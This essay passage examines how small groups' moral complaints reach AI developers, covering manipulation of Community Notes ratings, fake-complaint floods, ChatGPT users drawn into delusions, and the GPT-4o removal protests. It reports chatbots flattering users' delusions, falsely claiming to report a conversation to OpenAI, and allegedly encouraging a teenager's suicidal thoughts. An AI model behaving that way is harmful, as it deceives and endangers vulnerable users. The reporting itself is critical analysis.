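X, formerly Twitter, has the best-studied system for limiting the influence of a small organized group. In Community Notes, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. The service first used majority rule. In March 2022 it began to require that raters with different points of view find a note helpful, a method researchers call bridging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents the change. Facebook and TikTok have since adopted versions of bridging.

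The system infers each rater's point of view from past ratings, using the formula

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall average tendency, i(rater) is how generous a rater is, and the two f values place the rater and the note on a scale between opposed camps. The remaining term, i(note), is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. X publishes a note only if i(note) is above 0.4, f(note) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and other conditions are met.

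Suppose 900 raters from one camp and 100 from the other judge a note, and 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second call it helpful. Majority rule would publish the note, since 82 percent of all raters approve. If the camps sit at 1 and −1, all raters are equally generous and μ is 0.2, the formula fits best with i(note) at 0.3 and f(note) at 0.4. That i(note) is below the 0.4 threshold, and another 10,000 ratings like those from the first camp would barely raise it. A campaign would need accounts that the system had already placed in both camps.

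This protection works against one-sided floods of ratings, but determined raters can still block notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. When about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, none of the helpful notes appeared, even though these raters acted independently. When hostile raters chose particular targets, 5 to 20 percent of all raters was enough. X's software removes raters who often disagree with the outcome, but once hostile raters exceeded roughly 12 percent, they shifted the outcome itself.

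Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm withheld more than 40 percent of helpful notes in every condition that imitated the real pattern of ratings. It withheld only about 1 percent in a small test where all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, so scarce ratings are probably a large part of the problem. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that 20 percent of raters on the real service produce 80 percent of the ratings.

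Bridging works poorly for complaints that divide people in a way the designers did not anticipate. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analyzed 212.9 million real ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. X's formula represents only one division. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those that also divided them little on the second, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but the formula recorded them as weakly appealing and lost the information that one group consistently supported them.

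Small language communities also had fewer notes published, mainly because their notes received fewer ratings. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the publication rate for Greek notes rose from 7.76 to 11.68 percent, above the worldwide rate of 10.85 percent. A group can therefore have fewer notes published even under a rule that treats it fairly, if it has too few members to supply the ratings.

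A rule that penalizes dissent may also change what dissenters say. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that raters in the minority increasingly voted with the majority over time, and that controversial posts received fewer notes than others. Its proposed alternative gives weight to raters whose judgments are consistent with their own past judgments, even if they usually disagree with everyone else. This might help the women who objected to the usual advice, but it would equally help a manipulator who rates consistently over time.

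Outsiders cannot always tell quality control from an organized effort to remove notes. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), published notes often disappear after people who usually disagree with the notes' supporters vote them down, and the ratings fit either explanation.

In 1975, requiring agreement across opposed groups would have kept sexual harassment off the company's agenda, because most supervisors didn't yet accept the concept and many women had never heard of it. This requirement, called bridging, is a reasonable test for a claim that people already understand, but a wrong that has only just been named would fail it at first, almost by definition.

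Some rules instead guarantee minorities a place. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways to pick a short list of opinions from a large consultation. With n participants, a list of k opinions satisfies "justified representation" if every group of at least n/k participants who all approve the same opinion includes at least one person who approves something on the list. If the forty women were among 200,000 participants, the company would need a list of 5,000 opinions before the guarantee covered them. The guarantee would then also cover any forty fake accounts that approved the same opinion, and it would be met for the women if just one of them approved an unrelated opinion on the list.

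### A low threshold for inquiry and a high one for change

A company can decide whether to look into a complaint separately from whether to change the model, but the fifth premise treats both as a single reaction. A few reports would be enough to open an inquiry, while changing the model's behavior would require a reason such as a reproduced fault, evidence of harm or an argument that survives objections. Drug regulators already work this way when they treat three reports as enough to flag a medicine but not to ban it.

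Opening an inquiry requires less evidence than changing the model because an unnecessary inquiry does less harm than an unnecessary change. Let p be the probability that a batch of complaints is about a real wrong, V the value of correcting it, C the effort an inquiry takes and D the damage from changing the model unnecessarily. An inquiry that would settle the matter is worthwhile if pV > C. Changing the model without one is worthwhile only if pV > (1 − p)D. Suppose V and D are each equivalent to 1,000 hours of staff time and C is 10 hours. The company should then open an inquiry whenever p is above 1 percent, but change the model at once only when p is above 50 percent. For forty messages from unknown accounts, p could easily fall between these thresholds.

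Fake complaints waste some staff time at such a company, but they don't change what the assistant tells millions of people. This is the best answer to the fifth premise, which remains true of any system that acts directly on anonymous counts. Giving this answer means accepting part of the larger argument, because a company that decides based on reasons is no longer relying on aggregate feedback alone. The answer also doesn't settle whether a sincere minority deserves to prevail.

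People could still attack the inquiry stage. With the same figures, inquiries are no longer worthwhile when fewer than 1 batch in 100 is about a real wrong, so someone who sent hundreds of plausible fakes could make the company give up on inquiries. Quick checks help, since an engineer can close a case if the assistant never gives the reply described. But these checks don't catch complaints that describe real behavior and misrepresent the harm. For example, a group that wanted the assistant to stop giving accurate information about vaccines could describe the assistant's replies truthfully, and reviewers would then have to examine the group's claims about who was wronged.

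An attacker could also try to discredit a sincere complaint by submitting many crude imitations of it. Reviewers who discover that 200 of 240 similar messages came from one source may discard the other 40 as well. A company that judges a complaint by its best-supported version is less likely to make this mistake, though a tired reviewer may not look for that version.

Overwhelming the reviewers with fake complaints may be the hardest attack to prevent. Suppose the staff can complete 20 inquiries a month and 400 batches qualify, most of them fake. If the staff take the largest first, whoever sends the most messages decides what they investigate. If they choose at random, a real complaint has a 5 percent chance of an inquiry each month and about a 46 percent chance within a year. The forty women might do better to take their complaint to a journalist or a lawyer, who would not have to put it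 in the same queue.

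## How newly named harms have reached AI developers

Journalists, lawyers and a Danish psychiatrist heard from people who had lost touch with reality while using chatbots, in some cases long before OpenAI published any measurement of the problem. In October 2025 the company estimated that signs of delusion and of emotional dependence each appeared in fewer than 1 in 500 weekly users, and it added both to its standard safety tests. In this case we can therefore follow a harm to a small group from the first warnings to a change in the product.

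### Two years of warnings

In an August 2023 editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested that chatbots could trigger psychosis in people prone to it. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he thought this could happen when people talk to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine, especially if the chatbot confirms their far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he gave hypothetical examples, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. He was relying on a gut feeling after trying ChatGPT and similar programs himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

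Users then began writing to Østergaard, and their relatives wrote even more often. Monthly views of his earlier editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), a second editorial submitted that July, described a move "from guesswork to emerging cases".

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives also received emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. These people were not complaining, and if they had rated their conversations, they would presumably have clicked thumbs up, as users of Anthropic's Claude tended to do in conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. A count of their ratings would have looked like success, but anyone who read the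 emails could see what the writers had come to believe.

The complaints often came from someone other than the affected user. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions a woman who complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, after her son had a "delusional breakdown". WIRED later obtained 200 complaints to the commission that mentioned ChatGPT. Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but at least seven described delusions, paranoia or similar crises. A reporter reading all 200 would almost certainly notice the pattern in those seven, which would have been too few to notice in OpenAI's usage statistics.

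Some users found the New York Times journalist Kashmir Hill through ChatGPT. She said it had repeatedly told people who were distressed or absorbed in conspiracy theories to contact her, according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. One of the people she wrote about was Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day and came to suspect that he was living in a simulation. In Canada, Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project, a support group where affected users and their families could compare experiences, much as the women in Lin Farley's class had done.

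The official channel worked badly for at least one user. Allan Brooks spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, he at first received automated messages. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, attributed part of his trouble to the model's tendency to agree with him (Fortune, 2025).

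Lawsuits followed. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who took his own life that April. They alleged that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*.

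### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

The shares of users and messages in this table are OpenAI's own estimates, published on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column applies the user shares to 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's total at the time.

| Sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
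|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the message figure for suicide also covers less explicit signs. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially, because small errors matter a great deal when counting something so rare. For example, a detector might catch 90 percent of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 of the rest. In a million users, it would find 630 of the 700 real cases and flag about 1,000 people by mistake. Counting the flags would give a total more than double the true figure.

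The company described its work as five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model, and keep measuring. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. So data from real conversations entered at the second step, after somebody had decided what to look for.

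OpenAI already tested how new models handled suicide and self-harm. It then added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes one of the new tests, which checks whether a model gives a disallowed reply to a user who shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

The first results suggest how much having a category for a harm can matter. The GPT‑5 version of August 2025 gave satisfactory replies in 77 percent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, for which OpenAI already had tests. The rate was only 50 percent for emotional reliance and 27 percent for other mental health problems. After the October update, the three rates were 91, 97 and 92 percent. But OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, and the three sets may not have been equally hard.

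OpenAI also used the same taxonomies to define the behavior it trained for and graded, so a high score partly shows that the model learned the grading criteria. Outside clinicians provide a more independent check, although OpenAI recruited them. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT‑4o. Two clinicians assessing the same reply agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time.

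### What ratings and usage data contributed

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not reveal the problem in any of these accounts. Østergaard thinks training on such feedback contributed to it by teaching chatbots to confirm whatever users believe, which is harmful to someone who is developing a delusion and needs to hear the contrary.

Usage data played a larger part, but mainly once people had asked the right question. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study that used automated classifiers to look for emotional engagement in ChatGPT conversations. They found it was rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. Adler later ran classifiers from this research on Brooks's conversation, and they flagged most of ChatGPT's messages for excessive agreement. OpenAI therefore had tools that could have picked out conversations like his, but the company "did not see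 the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening", according to the Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

*Chatbots and delusions* describes a similar case, a single conversation in which Østergaard posed as a user with at least mild mania. ChatGPT praised his energy, helped him flirt by text with a waitress behind his family's back, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency based on astrology. Østergaard concedes that he may have led it on, but ChatGPT showed no sign of recognizing the danger until he revealed his purpose and asked whether it could see the problem. It then described the danger accurately.

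The case supports the claim that aggregate feedback alone is not enough, but it is an easy case. Psychiatrists have long had a concept of delusion, and almost nobody thinks a chatbot should encourage delusions. The new idea was that a popular product might be doing so. The people harmed often couldn't say what was wrong because they believed what the chatbot told them, so doctors and relatives had to say it for them. Carmita Wood, by contrast, knew that something was wrong but lacked a concept that would make others see it.

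OpenAI also acted before anyone had established that chatbots cause psychosis. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses the popular name only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claims. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard's group searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, mostly by strengthening delusions. This is about 0.07 percent, the same as OpenAI's figure, but the two numbers measure different things. The records include only what patients told staff and staff wrote down, and the researchers stress that they can't prove causation. Chatbots also seemed to help some patients, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

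Research in 2026 has not settled the matter. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August, found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Chatbots have changed faster than the evidence about them, but the problem remains. In a study summarized in JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, all three versions of ChatGPT often answered psychotic messages inappropriately or only partly appropriately, though GPT‑5 did better than the free version that most people use. OpenAI's August safety report on GPT‑5.6 still included scores for emotional reliance and mental health, so the company was still using the new categories after the news coverage that preceded them had ended.

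### The users who wanted GPT‑4o back

Another small group of ChatGPT users brought a very different complaint to OpenAI in 2025. On August 7, OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default model and removed GPT‑4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing the model each day, according to OpenAI (2026).

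Counting free users, who could not select GPT‑4o, makes this group look smaller. If 1 user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. The number of people was also similar to the number in OpenAI's safety estimates. OpenAI had introduced new tests partly because an estimated 0.07 percent of users showed signs of psychosis, but it now treated GPT‑4o's 0.1 percent share as a reason to retire the model. Group size alone can't explain this difference. The company regarded signs of psychosis as a danger to prevent, and attachment to GPT‑4o mostly as a preference that newer models could satisfy.

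Many protesters described the removal as a wrong. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT‑4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Others mourned a friend or objected that a creative business had lost a tool without warning.

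Lai then searched the posts for language about losing a choice and language about rights, such as consent or a voice in decisions. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. The share was 51.6 percent among the 31 posts with words like "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief were not significantly more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice. Lai concludes that the way OpenAI imposed the change helped turn private losses into a shared claim about fair treatment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public.

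A larger study found that the protesters demanded much more than the model's return. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Nearly half of the intelligible posts made a specific demand. The table shows how common some of the demands were among the posts that made any; a post could make more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
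|---|---|
| Explanations and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Continued access to GPT‑4o | 42% |
| An end to hidden switching and other changes in behavior | 21% |
| More control over the choice of model | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted, delusional or fake | 13% |
| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |

The table's classifications may be unreliable because GPT‑4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, did the sorting. Wu has not yet checked how it classified demands. For users' reasons, a preliminary test on 200 posts found moderate to substantial agreement between a human and the majority verdict of five AI models, but it didn't measure the accuracy of GPT‑4o mini alone. Accounts posted about ten times on average, so a few committed people could have written a large share of the posts.

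The protesters and the researchers who studied them have tried out several names for the wrong. One paper that Wu cites calls the loss "dispossession". Lai proposes "platform-bound companionship" for the risk created when a company's companion can exist only on its own service, so a user who loses it has nowhere else to go. It is too early to tell whether any of these terms will be adopted the way "sexual harassment" was.

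### Why observers disagree about the protesters' claim

Some observers consider the attachment itself the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief at losing an attachment, rather than a rational judgment that the newer models were less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, the protests are evidence that OpenAI was right to retire GPT‑4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that critics had long considered the model too agreeable. The warmth that users missed may have been partly flattery that their own ratings had rewarded.

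The protesters can reply that this explains their feelings without answering their claim. People also grieve when a landlord evicts them, and their grief does not show that the eviction was fair. OpenAI's taxonomy of emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from attachment that damages a person's relationships, well-being or duties, and nobody has shown that most of GPT‑4o's users had the damaging kind of attachment. A demand for fair notice also doesn't depend on attachment, since someone who had built a business around the model could make the same demand.

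A company may still owe its customers less than they expect. Keeping an old model running costs money, and OpenAI had never promised to do it forever. A user could have a real complaint about sudden removal without having a right to permanent access. And if GPT‑4o was more dangerous for users in distress, keeping it available for people who loved it would have exposed others to harm. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how many users the model helped or hurt, and partly about what a company owes to people who have come to depend on its product.

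The emotional reliance category that OpenAI created to protect one group may have made it harder to hear the other. A post that says "I lost my friend" could be a symptom of unhealthy reliance, a complaint about how OpenAI behaved, or both. A reviewer whose only heading was emotional reliance would probably file it there. The protesters noticed this, since about one in eight of their posts making demands objected to how people portrayed them. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff had written on X that GPT‑4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

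OpenAI says the complaint directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, which gained more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also gave users two weeks' notice of the final removal, after giving almost none in August. These changes addressed what the company described as a preference for GPT‑4o's style and a need for more time. OpenAI did not mention the demand for accountability, which was the most common demand in Wu's data.

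### Asking the public about OpenAI's rules

Both groups had to attract attention through letters, lawsuits or hashtags. Developers have also set up procedures that ask people for their views and reasons before anyone protests. OpenAI's procedures concern its Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as an evolving document with a process for changing individual rules. In early 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed both the model's behavior and proposed rules.

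OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people that August. Participants ranked replies to set prompts on subjects where values differ, and explained their rankings in writing. OpenAI then compared their preferences with its rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80 percent agreement and says that participants were originally from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. According to Longterm Wiki, it adopted some (including changes to its guidelines on political content), deferred others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also released the data for others to analyze.

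Participants could introduce a new concept in their written explanations, which a thumbs-down does not allow. But OpenAI had written the prompts, so someone with a complaint about another subject had no obvious place to raise it. The company also looked for patterns of disagreement among a thousand participants, so it could miss one person's explanation, even a good one.

A sample of this size may not include anyone who holds the concept. If 2 percent of people hold it, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about twenty of them. If 1 in 10,000 holds it, there is a 90 percent chance that the sample will contain none. Complaints by letter are less prone to this problem, because the people with the strongest reason to speak choose to write.

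### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how the model should think and behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write an experimental version. The organizers chose participants to reflect the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, including principles the organizers had not thought of. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

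The organizers then kept statements that had support across different opinion groups. Participants could easily have submitted a statement about a newly named wrong, but it would have been hard to get accepted, for the same reason that it would fail a test of agreement between opposed camps on X. At least one minority's concern did reach a released model this way. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the exercise about respect for people with disabilities to the constitution for Claude 3. However, disabled people's claims already had a well-known vocabulary, and a majority could support them without having experienced the problem.

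In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a much longer text that explains the reasons behind them. The company expects parts of the text to prove mistaken and plans to revise it. It consulted outside specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology, and collected comments from Claude models, rather than polling a sample of the public. In the text, Anthropic also invites Claude to object if it disagrees after reflection.

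A specialist in such a consultation can introduce any concept. Nobody is counting votes, so one good argument could be enough if the drafters recognize it as good. An ordinary user has no defined way to take part, so a woman with the complaint of 1974 would need one of the specialists to make it for her. Explaining the reasons for a rule does help people challenge it, since they can show that the reasons don't apply to their case or lead to a different rule.

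### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed a procedure in which a value held by few people can prevail if others judge it wiser. They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond. It asks about the reasons for their opinion until it identifies what they would pay attention to when making such a choice. It summarizes this on a "values card", which the participant can correct, and the system merges cards that express the same value. Participants then read short stories about someone who moves from one value to another and judge whether that person has become wiser. These judgments become arrows between values, which together form the moral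 graph. The values that the arrows most consistently point to rank highest.

Suppose 480 participants hold value A and 20 hold value B. A would easily win an ordinary vote. But if 100 people compare the two and 60 judge that moving from A to B makes someone wiser, the procedure draws an arrow from A to B, even if most of those 60 started with A. It counts people's considered judgments of a value separately from the number who already hold it.

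In the trial, values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, even though the researchers had not told the system whom to treat as an expert. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked wisest. These results show that participants accepted the procedure, but they are weaker evidence that it found wiser values. The trial produced a graph and did not change a released model.

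Participants could introduce values nobody had anticipated, because the cards came from their interviews. But the question was fixed in advance, and a language model wrote the cards. The model might have rephrased an unfamiliar idea as a familiar one, or merged two cards despite the one difference that mattered. A participant could correct her own card only if she noticed that the wording didn't express what she meant.

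Before the women of 1974 could have contributed, someone would have had to choose a question about a supervisor's unwanted touching. One of the women might then have told the interviewer that she would consider whether she or the man was being asked to change. The card would not have needed the words "sexual harassment". Other participants would have read a short story about a woman who stops trying to avoid her supervisor and starts to ask why she should have to. The card's success would have depended on whether they thought she had become wiser or merely harder to work with.

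## Whether a few users' moral claim should change a model

The story on the values card would not have settled whether the women were right, however its readers judged it. Suppose the company of 1974 fully understands the complaint of forty users that advice to keep out of a supervisor's way wrongs any woman who gets it. Even if the complaint is sincere, the company still has to decide how much the claim should count when most users are satisfied.

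People who urge caution can argue that many newly proposed wrongs are not really wrongs, and that concepts of harm can expand without good reason. They can also argue that a model with a billion users should not adopt a moral view few of them share, and that combining many people's judgments corrects individual errors. People who want the company to respond can argue that past moral advances began with few people, that every society is probably committing some serious wrong it hasn't recognized, and that the people affected have evidence others lack.

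### Mistaken claims and expanding concepts

The best-known minority moral claims are the ones that most people later accepted, which makes such claims look more reliable than they are. The American campaign against alcohol also began with a minority's moral conviction, and it won a constitutional amendment that the country later repealed. Even John Stuart Mill, in his classic defense of dissent, *On Liberty* (1859), thought that only a few people's experiments would be "likely to be any improvement on established practice".

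A low success rate among minority moral claims is a reason to doubt one that nobody has examined, but only a weak reason to doubt one that has survived objections. Prevailing views may have a poor record too. Mill observed that every age has held opinions that later ages found false or even absurd.

The worry about expanding concepts comes from psychology. Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, described how the field's concepts of harm had widened to include new kinds of conduct (horizontal creep) and milder cases (vertical creep). His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) recount in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* that researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. The term later spread to adults at work, to shunning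 and online abuse, and to single or unintended acts between equals.

Haslam and colleagues cite a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which words such as "harassment" and "trauma" became more frequent and some concepts broadened. The evidence for vertical creep is weaker. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed findings for five concepts, including grief and trauma. A comparison of editions of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis found no general loosening of criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses, such as autism, expanded.

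But expansion is not evidence of error. Haslam (2020) stresses that "concept creep" was meant to describe a change, not condemn it. Women widened "sexual harassment" horizontally by extending it to hostile workplaces, and the Supreme Court later agreed. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular accounts of the growing attention to harm, one that people are noticing suffering they used to tolerate and the other that they are becoming fragile. Either could be true of a particular expansion, and finding out which requires examining the cases it adds.

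Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, argues that such disputes are less about understanding than people suppose. Spanish speakers use one word, *dedos*, for fingers and toes without confusing them. Likewise, people can tell a remark in the street from years of abuse at work even if they call both harassment, and they can recognize a wrong from a good description without having a word for it. A wider term mainly redirects attention. If a university has publicly promised to act on sexual harassment, its staff must spend time on whatever people accept as sexual harassment, which leaves less time for other problems.

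If Kitsik is right, Carmita Wood may have needed the concept of sexual harassment, which Fricker says she lacked, less to make herself understood than to make an institution act. Adding a heading to an AI company's rules would have a similar effect, because its reviewers and engineers would have to deal with every case under it. This is a reason to be careful about adding headings, but it is a weak objection to a model that can understand what a user means.

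### One moral view for a billion users

A columnist who adopts an unpopular moral view reaches people who chose to read the column. If ChatGPT were changed to reflect one, this would affect the advice given to more than a billion people, most of whom would not know that anything had changed. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) calls it domination when one party simply imposes its view on others. A company that wrote forty users' conviction into every relevant answer could fairly be accused of that.

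But the usual advice also expresses a moral view, so it is no more neutral than the alternative. A woman who asks what to do about a supervisor who touches her will get an answer that treats the touching either as something for her to manage or as something he and her employer must stop. Even a refusal to answer would leave her to manage it. Most users accept the usual advice, which may be a good reason to keep it as the default.

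### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a precise form of the claim that large numbers correct individual error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct regardless of how the group votes. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group, and approaches certainty.

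For 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 97.9 percent of the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right about 2.1 percent of the time, far less often than a single voter chosen at random.

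A missing concept can put most voters below one half. Suppose people must judge whether the usual advice wrongs the woman who receives it. Those who have the concept of sexual harassment judge such cases correctly 90 percent of the time. The others think of the touching as bad manners or a private matter, and are right 30 percent of the time. If 2 percent of voters have the concept, the average probability of being right is

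0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.312

and a majority of 101 will almost always be wrong. Adding voters makes this worse until more than a third of them have the concept. At that point the average passes one half, and larger numbers begin to help.

The missing concept also makes the voters' errors correlated. People who have never met can make the same mistake because something has influenced them all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared language and concepts among such influences. Suppose people's concepts suit three questions in four, and each voter is right 70 percent of the time on those questions. On the rest, their concepts mislead them and each is right 30 percent of the time. The average is still 60 percent, but a majority of 101 voters is right only about 75 percent of the time, compared with 97.9 percent if the voters were independent. A majority of a billion would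 do no better, because nearly everyone's judgment is biased in the same direction on a quarter of the questions.

The theorem also assumes that everyone is answering the same question. A thumbs-up usually means that the user liked a reply, so even a large majority of thumbs-ups is almost no evidence about the women's claim.

None of this shows that the women are right, since the example assumed that their concept improved their judgment. A bad concept would make its holders' judgments worse, and if the forty women had all learned it at one meeting, their errors would be correlated too. The company can't use the theorem to decide which group has the better concept. It can conclude only that agreement among people who share the same concepts is weaker evidence than one would expect from their number.

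A popular assistant could weaken that evidence further. If it gives everyone the same moral advice, the advice becomes another shared influence on their judgments, which makes their later approval of it less independent. The same would happen if the company adopted the women's view.

Discussion can help when voters lack a concept, because they can learn what considerations others are relying on. Their judgments may then become more alike, but each person judges from more information. In the example, the average improves whenever someone learns the concept.

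### Advances that began with few people

Mill held that wise and noble things generally begin with one individual, and the abolition of slavery seems to support him. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on abolition with John Newton, an English slave trader. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. If asked earlier to rate a book of advice for slave traders, he might well have approved of it.

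The historian Christopher Brown argues that abolition was not inevitable. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he points out that people questioned slavery in many civilizations and enslaved people sometimes rebelled, but no campaign against it had lasting success before the British movement of the 1700s. If abolition had been bound to happen, he would expect several independent movements. On this view, a society can approve of a grave wrong for thousands of years, so a company can't assume that its users' average opinion will eventually correct itself.

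The weakness in this argument is that failed and misguided movements also began with few people, so being a small minority is no sign of being right. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a change by how it came about, because judging it by its result would assume an answer to the moral question. If people changed their norms because they learned something, for instance by correcting a bias or trying a different way of living, that is a reason to think the change was progress. The company could not have told from a sudden rise in thumbs-downs after the Ithaca speak-out whether users had learned something or were following a fashion. It would have had to ask them what had changed their minds.

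Anderson's work also supports the premise that people affected by a wrong have evidence others lack. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines experiments with systems of free labor in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery. Freed people contested the terms, and Anderson argues that this was critical in shaping how their societies understood freedom. She thinks systematic moral biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results.

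An employer might have thought workers were free once nobody owned them, but the workers knew how the new terms affected their lives. Similarly, a woman who has followed the usual advice knows what she gives up by planning each day around avoiding a man. A satisfied user who has never had to do this lacks that evidence.

But affected people can be wrong about their own situation. The users whose delusions ChatGPT confirmed were the people most affected, but their relatives often saw the problem first. Personal experience is also better evidence of what a practice does to someone than of what rule should replace it. And if everyone affected should take part, the supervisors must have a say too. The premise gives the company a good reason to ask the women what happened and why they object, but it doesn't oblige the company to accept their conclusion.

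### Wrongs that nobody has recognized

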